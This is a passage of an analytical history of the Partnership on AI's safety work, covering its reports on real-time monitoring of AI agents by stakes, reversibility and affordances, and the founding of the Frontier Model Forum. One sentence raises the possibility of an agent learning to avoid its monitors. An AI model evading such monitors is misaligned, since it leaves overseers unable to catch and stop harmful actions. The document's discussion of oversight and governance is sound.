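Around 2025 the Partnership seems to have renamed its safety program. One copy of its website from that year has a menu entry for "Safety-Critical AI", and another copy has "AI Safety" in the same place. The new name no longer limits the program to applications where failure can injure or kill, but the Partnership may simply have adopted the common term. Srikumar had held the title "Lead for AI Safety" since at least 2023, and by then governments were using the phrase too.

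The program's recent work is about AI agents in the newer sense of the word, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks for people. In September 2025 it published Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Stanford and several policy institutes. They recommended automatic monitors that watch an agent as it works and either stop it or call in a person when something looks wrong. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on three things:

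- Stakes: how serious a failure would be. Scheduling a meeting is low, and altering critical code is high.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the action. Sending money or deleting records is hard to undo, and working in a test environment is safe.
- Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

Irreversibility was also part of the danger that Dafoe and Russell saw in superintelligence. The examples here, bank transfers and lost data, are on a very different scale. The paper focuses on agents that fail to do what users want, and the monitors it proposes would help less if an agent learned to avoid them.

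According to the Partnership's *Agents of Change*, a grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported this work, and the Partnership was forming a new AI Safety Steering Committee to continue it. A later Partnership report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software used to build AI agents often does not produce the records companies would need to monitor those agents. In September 2026, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, argued that global cooperation on safety "can't wait" (GZERO Media, *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances*, 2026).

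Safety has also become more prominent. In 2026 the Partnership's home page featured six resources, including the 2023 guidance and the two reports on monitoring agents. The other three covered synthetic media, labor and the checking of AI systems more broadly. None was mainly about bias. A home page is a rough measure, but this selection contrasts sharply with Lyons's letter. The Partnership still addresses fairness, and its *Annual Report 2025* has a separate section on inclusivity and discrimination.

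None of this shows what the founders wanted in 2016. By 2023 the companies were selling general-purpose systems, and governments were asking about their dangers. The Partnership may have moved toward long-term safety because the problem had become less distant, roughly as supporters of the common-ground view would have expected. Defenders of the displacement view could reply that the Partnership took up the subject only after everyone else had.

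### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a separate body for the safety of the most advanced models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already belonged to the Partnership. Since they founded another organization anyway, they may not have thought the Partnership was the right place for this work.

The Forum's agenda was much closer to long-term safety research than the Partnership's pillars had been. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. It also listed emergent behaviors, which are abilities and habits that nobody planned. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said companies must make sure AI "remains under human control", a phrase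 that does not appear in the Partnership's founding documents. Dario Amodei, a former Partnership board member who now ran Anthropic, expected the Forum to play "a vital role" in sharing research on frontier safety.

The companies and their philanthropic partners also promised more than $10 million for a fund to support independent safety research, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. That was more than the Partnership's projected revenue for 2019, although the two sums were for different years and purposes.

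This is fairly good evidence that the Partnership had left a gap in technical research on the most capable systems, but poor evidence that anyone had left it on purpose. The companies may have wanted a smaller group because developers of similar models can discuss dangerous abilities and security weaknesses more freely among themselves. The Partnership had more than a hundred partners, many of which had never trained a large model.

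The other important difference is membership. Only organizations that develop and deploy frontier models could join the Forum, so groups like the ACLU could advise it but not join. The day before the Forum launched, the Partnership had publicly called on developers to work out safeguards "with Civil Society and Academia". The Partnership may have known the Forum was coming, or the timing may have been a coincidence, since the White House had just announced voluntary commitments from the four companies behind the Forum and others. The four companies promised to consult civil society about the Forum's design and to set up an advisory board.

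For critics of self-regulation, the Forum repeated the Partnership's main weakness and removed one of its safeguards, the half of the board seats held by outsiders. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum a trade organization and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told him that regulators would always know less than the companies but could still make the rules, and that policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence.

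The companies kept working with the Partnership, and in their announcement they praised its "important contributions". All four helped with the foundation-model guidance that it published three months later. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were still on its list of partners in 2025, but Anthropic was not.
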